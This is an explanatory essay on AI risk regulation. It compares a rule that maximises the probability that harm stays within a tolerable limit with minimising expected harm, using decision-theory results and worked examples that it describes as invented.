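# Setting AI risk thresholds by the probability that harm stays within an acceptable limit

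## What a risk threshold is and what the acceptability rule says

A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk an activity may carry before someone has to stop it or make it safer. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades, but the idea is newer in artificial intelligence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reported that AI companies did not seem to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, although 16 of them had just promised at a summit in Seoul to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable.

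To set such a limit, a regulator could cap the average harm that a system is likely to cause, or require a high probability that the harm stays within some tolerable amount. The same system can pass one of these rules and fail the other.

In safety work, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this definition, used in the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, with the looser one in business standards. The general standard ISO 31000, for example, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. The narrower definition suits a regulator better because it keeps benefits out of the measurement. Koessler and colleagues note that benefits are considered later, when someone decides how much risk is acceptable.

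### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold specifies a likelihood and a severity. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of no more than a 10% chance per year that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. To apply this threshold, an assessor has to estimate a probability that depends on who might attack, how much the model would help them and how good the defences are.

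A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. OpenAI places a model at its "High" level for cybersecurity if the model can develop working zero-day remote exploits (attacks through flaws that the defender does not yet know about) against well-defended systems, or can meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. An assessor can test for much of that in a laboratory. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a model that reaches the next level, Critical, needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. That finding concerned Astra's capabilities, not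 how probable an attack with its help was or how much damage would follow.

Companies mostly use capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, explains that risk is hard to measure because AI has little accident history, may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and affects society in ways that are hard to model. But a capability is only a proxy for risk, since the same model is more dangerous where many capable people want to misuse it and society is poorly prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was.

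Their remedy was to connect the two kinds of threshold. A company would first set a risk threshold. It would then build a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to harm, and use it to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would cross that threshold. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would test for it from then on.

A capability test settles only half of the decision, because someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable after safeguards and in what form to express it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) separates an "enabling" threshold, at which a model without extra safeguards could make extreme harm possible, from an "acceptable" threshold, which determines whether the model is safe enough to release with safeguards in place. The word "sufficiently" in OpenAI's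 policy refers to the second threshold.

### Satisficing, and the target nobody knows

The economist Herbert Simon gave the standard form to the idea of judging an option by whether it is good enough. During a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–35, he found two officials who agreed on the aims of the city's playgrounds but continually argued over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that they could not do this because nobody could measure what either kind of spending achieved.

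Two decades later Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), described a procedure for people in that position. The chooser sets an aspiration level, the least that would count as satisfactory, then examines the options one after another and takes the first that meets it. Simon called this satisficing. In one of the article's examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon defended counting both $16,000 and $25,000 as satisfactory, though $25,000 is plainly better, because the seller may have to accept or refuse the $16,000 before any other offer arrives.

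In Simon's account, the aspiration level also rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. This makes sense for someone selling a house, but a safety limit that loosened whenever no product could meet it would not protect people.

The procedure is harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. In one version of the rule, Simon counted an option as satisfactory only if every outcome it might lead to was satisfactory, and he acknowledged that there might be no such option. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, start from the more usual case, in which an option may or may not reach the target, and say the chooser should pick the option most likely to reach it. They then drop the assumption that the chooser knows the target. They point out that a government contractor often has an exact specification to meet, while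 a commercial firm usually has to guess what its customers will require.

Someone saving for retirement, for example, has an uncertain target. The saver wants enough wealth for a satisfactory income but does not know how much that is, because it depends on future prices. Suppose the saver thinks the amount needed will be $800,000 (probability 30%), $1 million (50%) or $1.3 million (20%). A cautious plan delivers exactly $1 million, which is enough in the first two cases, so it has an 80% chance of being satisfactory. A bold plan delivers either $1.5 million or $700,000, with equal probability. Its average is higher, at $1.1 million, but only the larger sum is enough, so it has a 50% chance of being satisfactory.

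The saver has no fixed line against which to call either plan good enough. All that remains is to compare the chances, and on that comparison the cautious plan wins. (The arithmetic assumes that the plans' returns have nothing to do with prices. Inflation often affects both, and Bordley and LiCalzi show that restating outcome and target in real terms, after inflation, can remove the link.)

The saver now compares all the plans and picks the best by a particular measure, which drops the part of Simon's idea about stopping at the first adequate one. Bordley and LiCalzi proved that, when target and outcome are independent, choosing this way is equivalent to maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of a function that scores how good each outcome is.

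### The acceptability rule and its rival

For harm the comparison turns round, since less is better. Let *H* be the harm: the uncertain amount of damage that an option causes over a stated period, in one unit such as deaths or dollars. Let *T* be the tolerable limit: the largest harm that counts as acceptable. *T* may be a known number, or it may be an uncertain quantity with a probability distribution of its own, like the wealth that the saver will need. The probability of acceptability is then

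P(*H* ≤ *T*),

the chance that the harm does not exceed the tolerable limit. The acceptability rule is to choose the option for which this probability is highest. No AI law or published paper appears to use the rule in full, with an uncertain limit. Applying it to AI therefore extends Bordley and LiCalzi's model, and the AI figures below are invented to show how it works.

Anyone who measures *H* has to choose whether to count all the harm that involves a system or only its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using very different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. A system can look harmless next to a dangerous competitor, so a limit on *H* means little until someone specifies the baseline.

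The rival rule is to minimise expected harm, the average of all possible harms, each weighted by its probability. If the possible harms are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, expected harm is *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + …

The two rules are easy to confuse. Campos and colleagues recommend that companies express their risk tolerance as "probability times severity", the formula for expected harm. But their example, less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage per year, is a cap on a probability.

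For example, suppose AI system A has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of damage in a year, system B has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion, and each otherwise causes none. Expected harm, which is probability times severity, is $10 million for both, so a regulator who minimises it has no reason to prefer either. If the tolerable limit is $50 million, system A stays within it with probability 90% and system B with probability 99%, so a regulator who follows the acceptability rule would choose B.

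The same method applies when the limit is uncertain. Suppose the regulator thinks the right limit is equally likely to be $50 million or $200 million, regardless of how much harm the systems cause. System A's bad outcome then has a 50% chance of being within the limit, so A's probability of acceptability rises to 90% + (10% × 50%) = 95%. System B's bad outcome exceeds both limits, so B stays at 99%.

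Many people will feel uneasy about preferring B, whose bad outcome is ten times as large. With these limits, B would score 99% even if that outcome were a thousand times as large, because the score depends only on whether the harm exceeds the limit. Expected harm does account for size. But for a regulator who wants to stay under a limit, it has the weakness that a likely moderate loss and an unlikely enormous one count the same whenever probability times size is equal.

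### Ranking, passing and reporting

A regulator could use P(*H* ≤ *T*) to rank options, set a pass mark, or simply require firms to report it, and the number must meet different requirements for each use.

The rule was built for ranking options. The regulator or the firm compares, say, a full release, a release to selected customers and a delay, and takes the option with the highest probability of acceptability. Only the order matters, so an error that inflates every option's figure by the same amount doesn't change the choice. But if *H* counts only harm, keeping the model off the market will usually come first, as it will under expected harm. Ranking therefore makes most sense between options with similar benefits, such as two sets of safeguards for one model. Otherwise the regulator has to account for the benefits separately.

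The pass mark, α, is the lowest probability of acceptability that the regulator will allow. A system passes if P(*H* ≤ *T*) ≥ α. With α at 95%, system A fails when the limit is known to be $50 million but just passes when the limit is uncertain in the way described above, although the system itself is unchanged. The 10% example from Campos and colleagues has the same form, with α at 90% and an acceptable year defined as one in which no language model enables damage to critical infrastructure.

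The acceptability rule applies Simon's "good enough" to the probability, so a firm whose system reaches the required probability need not look for a safer one. Koessler and colleagues similarly describe the simplest kind of risk threshold as one that lets the company choose any safety measures that bring the risk below the limit. But the rule requires an accurate estimate of the probability, not just a correct ranking of systems. If the true probability is 94% and the firm's estimate is 96%, an unacceptable system passes.

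Reporting is the least demanding use of the rule. The firm estimates the probability and gives it to the regulator, but the estimate does not automatically trigger any action. This is closest to what Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024. They argued that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk were unreliable and a strict threshold would give firms an incentive to produce low estimates. A report can also include the whole distribution of *H*, which would let the regulator substitute a different tolerable limit and see how much the probability changes.

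Whether the regulator sets a pass mark or only asks for a report, it relies on a figure that the firm would like to be high. The figure therefore needs to be auditable, meaning that an outsider can check it from evidence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that thresholds in general be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on where a model stands. Evaluators who apply the same mistaken formula will also agree, so agreement alone is not enough.

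An outsider also has to see where the inputs came from. Ziosi and colleagues similarly say that a risk register, the file in which an organisation lists the risks it has identified, should record its scope, assumptions and methods, and each later change, to support an audit. For P(*H* ≤ *T*), a comparable file would hold the evidence for the distribution of *H*, a record of who chose *T* and why, and a calculation that the outsider can rerun.

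How much harm a society should tolerate is partly a value judgement, so it cannot be tested against evidence in the way an estimate of harm can. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should make that judgement through democratically legitimate processes. An auditor could still check that the firm used the limit it was given.

A regulator has to decide whether to judge AI systems by their expected harm or by the probability that their harm stays within a tolerable limit. It also has to determine whether anyone outside the firm could verify that a system meets the standard.

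## Why the acceptability rule can equal maximising expected utility

If the tolerable limit *T* is independent of the harm *H*, a regulator who compares options by P(*H* ≤ *T*) can always make the same choices as one who scores every possible outcome and averages the scores. Every distribution of the limit has a set of scores that ranks the options identically, and every bounded set of scores has a matching distribution. With one particular distribution, the acceptability rule amounts to minimising expected harm.

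### The proof

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, proved the general result for gambles over money, where more is better. Let *X* be the uncertain amount that an option pays, between a worst amount *w* and a best amount *b*. Let *U* be a utility function, which gives each amount a score. The score must never fall as the amount rises, must not be the same for every amount, and must be bounded, meaning that it stays between two fixed values.

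The proof begins by rescaling the scores:

*u*(*x*) = (*U*(*x*) − *U*(*w*)) / (*U*(*b*) − *U*(*w*)).

The new score, *u*, is 0 for the worst amount and 1 for the best. Ranking the options by their average *u* gives the same order as ranking them by their average *U*, because subtracting the same number from every score and then dividing by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the averages.

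The function *u* rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, as does a cumulative distribution function, which gives, for each number *x*, the probability that some random quantity is at most *x*. (A cumulative distribution function must also be continuous from the right, a technical condition that Castagnoli and Li Calzi assume for *U*.) There is therefore a random amount *T*, called the target, for which P(*T* ≤ *x*) = *u*(*x*). The utility of an amount *x* is then the probability that *x* is enough to meet the target.

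The last step needs *T* to be independent of *X*. That is always possible to arrange, since nothing stops us from drawing *T* with a random device that has no connection to how the options turn out. For an option with a finite number of possible payoffs,

E[*u*(*X*)] = Σ *u*(*x*) P(*X* = *x*)
= Σ P(*T* ≤ *x*) P(*X* = *x*)
= Σ P(*T* ≤ *x* and *X* = *x*)
= P(*T* ≤ *X*).

The first line is the definition of expected utility, and the second replaces each utility with the probability equal to it. The third line relies on independence, which lets us multiply two probabilities to get the probability that both events happen. The last line adds up all the ways the payoff can meet the target. If the payoffs vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

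The argument also works in reverse. Given an independent uncertain target *T*, we can define a utility function *u*(*x*) = P(*T* ≤ *x*), as *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (2013) also notes. The retirement saver has three possible targets, so this utility function rises in steps. It is 0 below $800,000, 0.3 from $800,000, 0.8 from $1 million and 1 from $1.3 million upwards. The bold plan's two equally likely payoffs have utilities of 1 and 0, so its expected utility is 0.5, the same as its chance of meeting the target.

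### Who found it, and what it requires

Others had seen parts of this earlier. Bordley, Tibiletti and Uberti (2015), in *A Target-Oriented Approach*, trace the equation to the economist Karl Borch, who showed in 1968 that ranking uncertain insurance prospects by their probability of survival is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Manski (1986; journal version 1988), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, studied a chooser who knows the target and maximises the probability of exceeding it. Manski found this idea in 1930 work by the mathematician Harald Cramér, and also found a 1951 remark by Kenneth Arrow that the rule is a case of expected utility. The utility function is then a single step, equal to 0 for any outcome that misses the target and 1 for any other.

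Bordley and LiCalzi extended the result to situations in which nobody supplies the probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out axioms for consistent choice under uncertainty. One of them, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two options lead to the same result in some circumstances, that result does not affect which option a person prefers. Savage proved that people who satisfy all the axioms choose as if they assigned a probability to every event and a score to every consequence, then picked the option with the highest average score.

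Savage's theorem proves that the scores exist but doesn't specify what they mean. Bordley and LiCalzi rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 and interpreted each score as the probability that the outcome meets an uncertain target. This gave them a second version of the theorem, in which the person maximises the probability of meeting that target. Both rules lead to the same choices, so a person's choices cannot show which rule they are following.

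The equivalence fails if the target varies with the outcome, because the third line of the proof no longer holds. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, showed that the general rule then corresponds to a looser theory, in which an outcome's value may depend on the circumstances in which it occurs. They also assume that outcomes lie within a fixed range, and warn that this is "not innocuous", because it keeps the utility function bounded. The bound is needed because the rule treats utilities as probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1.

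The outcome also has to be a single number. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that a utility function over several attributes cannot always take the form of a probability of meeting targets. A regulator that scored deaths, financial losses and power cuts separately could not assume that the two approaches agree.

### The same result for harm

Extending the result to AI harm, again with invented figures, means running the scores the other way, because less harm is better. Let

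*d*(*h*) = P(*h* > *T*),

the probability that a harm of size *h* exceeds the tolerable limit. This is 0 for a harm that is certainly tolerable and 1 for a harm that is certainly not. It works as a disutility, a measure of how bad each amount of harm is. If *H* and *T* are independent, averaging *d* over all the harms that an option might cause gives the probability that its harm exceeds the limit, by the same steps as before. So

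P(*H* ≤ *T*) = 1 − E[*d*(*H*)],

and the option with the highest probability of acceptability is the one with the lowest expected disutility. (Subtracting from 1 changes nothing of substance: as *Utility-Probability Duality* points out, expected utility and expected disutility on this scale always add up to 1.)

System A from the earlier example has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. That harm has an even chance of exceeding the uncertain limit, so its disutility is 0.5. The system's expected disutility is 10% × 0.5 = 0.05, and subtracting this from 1 gives the same 95% probability of acceptability as before.

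A harm exactly equal to the limit is acceptable here, because *T* is defined as the largest acceptable harm. *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty* (LiCalzi, 1998) instead assumes that people treat just reaching a target as good when they stand to gain and as bad when they stand to lose. The treatment of ties matters only if harm and limit have a real chance of being exactly equal, as they might if a law set a limit of 100 deaths and an option was expected to cause exactly 100. When the limit can take any value in a continuous range, an exact tie has probability zero.

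### When the rule is the same as minimising expected harm

Suppose the regulator knows only that the limit, *T*, lies between 0 and a maximum *M*, and treats every value in that range as equally likely. Suppose also that no option can cause more harm than *M*.

A harm of size *h* is then acceptable if the limit falls in the stretch from *h* to *M*, which makes up a fraction (*M* − *h*)/*M* of the range. So

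P(*h* ≤ *T*) = 1 − *h*/*M*.

Averaging over the harms that the option might cause gives

P(*H* ≤ *T*) = 1 − E[*H*]/*M*.

Since *M* is the same for every option, the probability of acceptability is highest exactly where expected harm is lowest. Bordley and colleagues give the corresponding result for wealth: an investor with a uniform target has a straight-line utility function, is neutral towards risk, and simply maximises expected wealth. (The straight line ends at *M*. Harms beyond it would all count as equally unacceptable, and the equation would no longer hold.)

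Suppose *M* is 1,000 deaths and the regulator is comparing two ways of releasing an AI system that have similar benefits. Option A is certain to cause 100 deaths. Option B has a 95% chance of causing none and a 5% chance of causing 1,000.

Option A is acceptable if the limit is at least 100 deaths, which has a probability of 0.90. Option B is acceptable if it causes no deaths but not if it causes 1,000, so the probability that it is acceptable is 0.95. The formula gives the same figures. Expected harm is 100 deaths for A and 50 for B, and dividing each by 1,000 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.90 and 0.95. A regulator who follows either rule chooses B.

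The formula also converts a pass mark into a cap on expected harm. If the probability of acceptability must be at least α, expected harm can be at most (1 − α)*M*. With α at 95% and *M* at 1,000, the cap is 50 deaths, so A fails and B just passes. Raising *M* to 2,000 would double the cap to 100, and A would pass, but the order of the options would stay the same because the regulator would still be comparing expected deaths. A regulator therefore needs a precise value of *M* to set a pass mark, but not to rank options.

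Under the acceptability rule, expected harm is the right measure only if the regulator considers a limit between 900 and 910 deaths just as likely to be correct as a limit between 0 and 10, as in the uniform case. Few officials would say that about any product. They might still minimise expected deaths for another reason, such as the view that every death matters equally. The theorem does not rule this out, and implies only that their choices would be the same.

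### How the distribution of the limit encodes caution

The increase in disutility between any two levels of harm is the probability that the limit lies between them. If the regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the limit is between 100 and 200 deaths, then going from 100 deaths to 200 adds 0.3 to the disutility. An additional death adds the most disutility where the limit is most likely to be, so the shape of the limit's probability distribution determines how the regulator weighs a guaranteed harm against a gamble.

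We can see this by adding an option C that causes 50 deaths for certain, which is the same expected harm as B. We then compare three distributions for the limit, all between 0 and 1,000 deaths. In the first, the limit is probably high, with a probability density that rises in a straight line from zero at 0 deaths to a peak at 1,000, so *d*(*h*) = (*h*/1,000)². The second is uniform. In the third, the limit is probably low, with a density that falls in a straight line from a peak at 0 deaths to zero at 1,000, so *d*(*h*) = 1 − (1 − *h*/1,000)². The probabilities of acceptability are as follows.

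| Distribution of the limit | A: 100 deaths for certain | B: 5% chance of 1,000 deaths | C: 50 deaths for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably high | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Uniform | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Probably low | 0.810 | 0.950 | 0.903 |

If the limit is probably high, the regulator prefers C to B, and even prefers A to B, although A causes twice as many deaths on average. The regulator is risk-averse and accepts a worse average to avoid the disaster. If the limit is uniformly distributed, B and C tie. If the limit is probably low, the regulator chooses B and runs a 5% risk of 1,000 deaths rather than accept 50 for certain.

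The stricter regulator is the one who risks disaster because a strict limit makes even 50 deaths fairly likely to be unacceptable, and once a harm has exceeded the limit, making it larger adds little or no disutility. Under a lenient limit, most small harms are acceptable, so nearly all of the disutility comes from the largest ones. "Caution" can therefore mean either intolerance of any harm or aversion to catastrophe, and under this rule a regulator who adopts a stricter distribution to be less tolerant of harm can lose their aversion to catastrophe.

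Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe the same thing for money, where it sounds more natural. They say a risk-averse person has a pessimistic benchmark, for which "the worst outcomes are the most likely to happen", and compare this to believing in Murphy's Law. The worst outcomes for money are small payoffs, so the target is probably low, whereas for deaths they are high death tolls, so the limit is probably high.

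A regulator might instead have a rough figure in mind, so that the limit is most likely to be near, say, 200 deaths and less likely to be much higher or lower. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that a target whose probability distribution has a single peak near the status quo produces the S-shaped utility function of prospect theory. In that theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, people are cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses.

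For harm, the equivalent is a regulator that is cautious below 200 deaths and gambles above. It would choose 100 deaths for certain over an even chance of 0 or 200, because 100 is almost surely within the limit and 200 may well not be. But it would choose an even chance of 0 or 800 deaths over 400 for certain, because 400 is almost surely too many and the gamble offers a 50% chance of an acceptable result.

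As the cluster tightens, the distribution approaches a known limit, which is the case Manski considered. Manski objected that the rule then treats too many options as equal. If the limit is known to be 200 deaths, options A and C both score 1, though C causes half as many deaths. Manski proposed breaking such ties with further critical values. A regulator could first compare options at 200 deaths, then use 75 deaths to compare those that tied, which would favour C.

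The shape also determines whether the choice of baseline matters. Suppose existing systems already cause 100 deaths a year, and the regulator could either include these in *H* or leave them out. Castagnoli and Li Calzi note that adding a fixed amount to every outcome can change a person's ranking of gambles unless the utility function is a straight line or an exponential curve. The uniform limit gives a straight line as long as the totals stay below *M*, so including the 100 deaths doesn't change the regulator's ranking, but it can under the limit that is probably high.

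Another option, D, has a 10% chance of causing 400 deaths and otherwise causes none. With that limit, A scores 0.990 and D scores 0.984 if we count only the deaths that each option adds. If we also count the existing 100 deaths, A scores 0.960 and D scores 0.966, so the order reverses although neither option has changed. A firm that could choose its own baseline might therefore be able to determine which option scores higher.

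### Whether an equivalent rule adds anything

A regulator may have reason to use the acceptability rule even if it always produces the same choices as maximising expected utility. LiCalzi admitted that the equivalence "would seem to leave no room for interesting questions", but argued that two equivalent languages can still differ in how easy they are to use and in what they help people explain. Bordley and LiCalzi similarly called the choice between the two a matter of convenience. They argued that organisations find targets easier to state and monitor than utilities, and that this is why bureaucracies use targets so much.

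Targets seem easier to state than utilities. The standard way to measure utility is to ask about gambles. To find the disutility of 100 deaths, an interviewer would ask an official what chance of 1,000 deaths, with no deaths otherwise, would be as bad as 100 deaths for certain. Few officials would want to answer that in public. Under the acceptability rule, the interviewer asks how likely it is that 100 deaths a year is more than the country should tolerate. An official can discuss that question, and evidence such as past legislation or public opinion can help answer it.

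According to the theorem, both questions should produce the same number, *d*(100), but in practice they may not. Suppose an official thinks it 60% likely that 100 deaths would be intolerable. Under the acceptability rule, the official must prefer a 59% chance of 1,000 deaths to 100 deaths for certain, though the gamble kills 590 people on average. Hardly anyone would accept that. The official answered sincerely about the limit, but was not asked how much worse 1,000 deaths would be than 100.

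Limits are easier to talk about partly because they hide the hard comparison. The equivalence is useful because it lets a regulator work out which gambles any proposed distribution of *T* would permit, and reject the distribution if those gambles are unacceptable. A regulator who thought only in terms of limits couldn't make this check.

The claim about monitoring is weaker when the limit is uncertain. An inspector can count a year's deaths and compare them with a limit of 50, but cannot look up the expected utility of a past decision. Bordley and LiCalzi add that the probability of meeting a target, unlike a utility, refers to a "potentially observable event". This is true for the saver, who will find out in retirement whether the money is enough. But there may never be an event that shows how many deaths from AI a society should have tolerated. An inspector can observe *H*, but can observe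 *T* only if someone eventually fixes it, for example by writing a figure into law.

The theorem guarantees that any bounded utility function has a matching uncertain limit, or target, but this target may be only a mathematical construction. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offered three readings of it: the value of staying out of the decision altogether, a threshold that the chooser knows only imperfectly, and a standard of what it would be fair to expect. They conceded that none of the three fully convinced them. The acceptability rule depends on the second reading, which makes sense only if there is something for the regulator to be uncertain about.

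LiCalzi's best evidence that targets help explain how people choose is the Allais paradox. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, 82% of people preferred a certain 2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400, and no single utility function allows both choices.

LiCalzi suggested that the offer of a certain 2,400 changes people's target. If their target starts out uniform between 0 and 2,500, and the offer leads them to put a weight of about 27% on exactly 2,400, they will take the certain money. When no option is certain, their target stays uniform and they prefer the gamble on 2,500.

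This supports describing people, including officials, as having targets. If a firm presented a system that was certain to cause 100 deaths a year, the officials assessing it might come to treat 100 as the natural limit, and the system would score better because of how the firm presented it. A regulator could guard against this by fixing the distribution of *T* before any firm submits a system.

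## When the acceptability rule and expected harm disagree

The acceptability rule matches expected harm when the regulator considers every limit up to a maximum, *M*, equally likely; no option can cause more harm than *M*; and the limit, *T*, is independent of the harm, *H*. If only independence holds, the rule still agrees with some utility function, but it may be one that few regulators would defend. Without independence, the rule may not agree with any single utility function.

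### Harm beyond the highest limit

Option A in the earlier example causes 100 deaths for certain, and option B has a 5% chance of causing 1,000. Suppose there is also an option E, which has a 1% chance of causing 100,000 deaths and otherwise causes none.

| How the regulator judges | A | B | E | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | B, A, E |
| Probability of acceptability, limit uniform from 0 to 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | E, B, A |
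| Probability of acceptability, known limit of 200 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 | A, E, B |

E ranks first under the uniform limit but last by a wide margin under expected harm, because it causes ten times as many deaths on average as A.

The formula for the uniform limit, 1 − E[*H*]/*M*, doesn't hold for harms beyond *M*, so it can't be used for option E, where it would give a score of 0. Option E's actual score is 99%, the chance that the disaster does not happen. The first 1,000 deaths are already certain to be unacceptable, so the next 99,000 don't lower the score any further.

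The score would still be 99% if the disaster killed everyone alive. Under the same limit, an option certain to kill 11 people scores 98.9%, so this regulator would prefer a 1% risk of human extinction to 11 certain deaths.

With a known limit of 200 deaths, the rule ignores how far harm falls below or above the limit. Option A ranks first because its 100 deaths count the same as none. Option B ranks below E because B's disaster is five times as likely, even though E's is a hundred times as large.

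A regulator could make the scores rank the options in the same order as expected harm by widening the range of possible limits. If every limit between 0 and 100,000 deaths is equally likely, A scores 99.9%, B 99.95% and E 99%, which matches that order. But the regulator would then have to believe there is a 99% chance that 1,000 deaths are tolerable. A pass mark of 95% would also allow up to 5,000 expected deaths, so all three options would pass. To keep the cap at 50 expected deaths, the regulator would need a pass mark of 99.95%.

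Whatever distribution the regulator uses for the limit, it can treat catastrophes as far worse than ordinary disasters only if it treats ordinary disasters as almost certainly acceptable. This is because the disutility of a harm is the probability that it exceeds the limit, which cannot be more than 1. If the regulator thinks it 50% likely that 1,000 deaths would be intolerable, no larger harm can count as more than twice as bad. For 100,000 deaths to count as a hundred times as bad as 1,000, the regulator must be at least 99% sure that 1,000 deaths would be tolerable.

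### Whether the size of a catastrophe should count

No published work appears to apply this result to catastrophic AI risk, so the arguments on both sides here are inferences from the theory.

The best reason to ignore the size of a catastrophe is that expected harm can depend almost entirely on a number that nobody can check. Suppose a firm and a regulator agree about an AI system except on the chance that it helps to cause a billion deaths. One puts it at 1 in 100,000 and the other at 1 in 10 million. That outcome adds 10,000 deaths to the first estimate of expected harm and 100 to the second, and either figure may be more than all the harm that anyone has measured. Under the acceptability rule, their scores differ by less than 0.00001, so they could still agree on whether the system met a pass mark of 95%, unless its score was almost exactly 95%.

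Castagnoli and Li Calzi point out a related weakness in averages. If a utility function is unbounded, some gambles have infinite expected utility, so a person who relies on expected utility cannot rank every pair of options. Expected deaths from AI can't be infinite because the population is finite, but the population is large enough for a very small probability of mass death to dominate the average.

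However, the acceptability rule gives this protection only if the regulator is willing to ignore small chances of catastrophe. A pass mark of 95% permits a 5% chance of a billion deaths. To exclude a chance of 1 in 100,000, the regulator would need a pass mark above 99.999%, and whether the system met it would depend on the estimate that the two analysts dispute. The rule lets the regulator leave that estimate out but doesn't make it more reliable, and leaving it out is hard to justify when the worst outcomes are the main reason for regulating.

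The acceptability rule also reflects an AI developer's interests better than the public's, because it ignores the size of extreme losses. Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe choosing by a known threshold as a "probability-of-ruin" criterion. Ruin is a natural cut-off for a company's owners, who lose their whole stake once its debts exceed its assets, whether by $1 million or $1 billion. Any further loss falls on the company's creditors. An AI developer facing claims for damages is in the owners' position, and the people it harmed are among the creditors.

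A regulator who wants to keep the acceptability rule can add a second, higher limit on harm and require a greater probability of staying within it. The rule might require a 95% chance that deaths stay within 1,000 and a 99.9% chance that they stay within 10,000. Option E meets the first requirement, since it has a 99% chance of staying within 1,000, but fails the second. Even with both limits, the rule doesn't account for how far deaths exceed 10,000. Banking regulators adopted an average of the worst losses because of the same weakness.

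### When the limit moves with the harm

Independence is harder to check than the range of the limit. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 0 or 100 deaths, and the limit is equally likely to be 50 or 150. The outcome is unacceptable only if there are 100 deaths and the limit is 50. If harm and limit are independent, that happens a quarter of the time, so the probability of acceptability is 0.75. If 100 deaths occur only when the limit is 150, the probability is 1. If they occur only when the limit is 50, it is 0.5.

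Expected harm is 50 deaths in all three cases. The disutility of 100 deaths is also the same, at 0.5, so anyone who averaged disutilities would get 0.75 every time. The correct formula is

P(*H* ≤ *T*) = Σ P(*H* = *h*) P(*T* ≥ *h* | *H* = *h*),

where the last term is the probability that the limit is at least *h*, given that the harm is *h*. Independence is what allows us to ignore the words after the comma.

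With AI, harm and the acceptable limit could rise together or move in opposite directions. If people use a system more than expected, it may cause more accidents but also bring more benefits, and the public may tolerate more harm in return. But a series of accidents may turn the public against the technology, lowering the limit as harm rises. A firm would have good reason to emphasise the first possibility. Even if everyone agrees on how likely each harm and each limit is, the system in the example meets a 95% pass mark only if the regulator accepts that harm and limit rise together.

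Castagnoli and LiCalzi worked out what a person is committed to if they allow for a correlation between the payoff and the target. Their theorems assume that different events affect the payoff and the target, though the two sets of events may be correlated. For example, a retirement saver's returns depend on the business cycle, while the amount needed depends on the saver's health.

The first theorem covers a finite number of possible circumstances, at least three of which matter to the person choosing. It assumes that the person ranks all the options consistently, prefers more money to less in any circumstance that matters, and has preferences that do not jump when payoffs change slightly. Castagnoli and LiCalzi proved that such a person obeys the sure-thing principle if and only if they are maximising the probability of meeting some uncertain target, which may be correlated with the payoffs.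 Both conditions are also equivalent to the person having a separate utility function for each circumstance and adding up the resulting utilities, which economists call state-dependent expected utility.

For harm, the separate functions are easy to write down. For each circumstance *i*, let

*D*ᵢ(*h*) = P(circumstance *i* occurs and *T* < *h*).

The probability that an option's harm exceeds the limit is the sum of *D*ᵢ for the harm it causes in each circumstance. Suppose the limit is 150 deaths when people use AI heavily and 50 when they use it lightly, and the two are equally likely. One system causes 100 deaths under heavy use and none under light use, so both terms are 0 and its probability of acceptability is 1.0. Another system causes 100 deaths under light use and none under heavy use. It exceeds the limit under light use, so that term is 0.5 and its probability of acceptability is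 0.5, although both systems have the same chance of causing 100 deaths.

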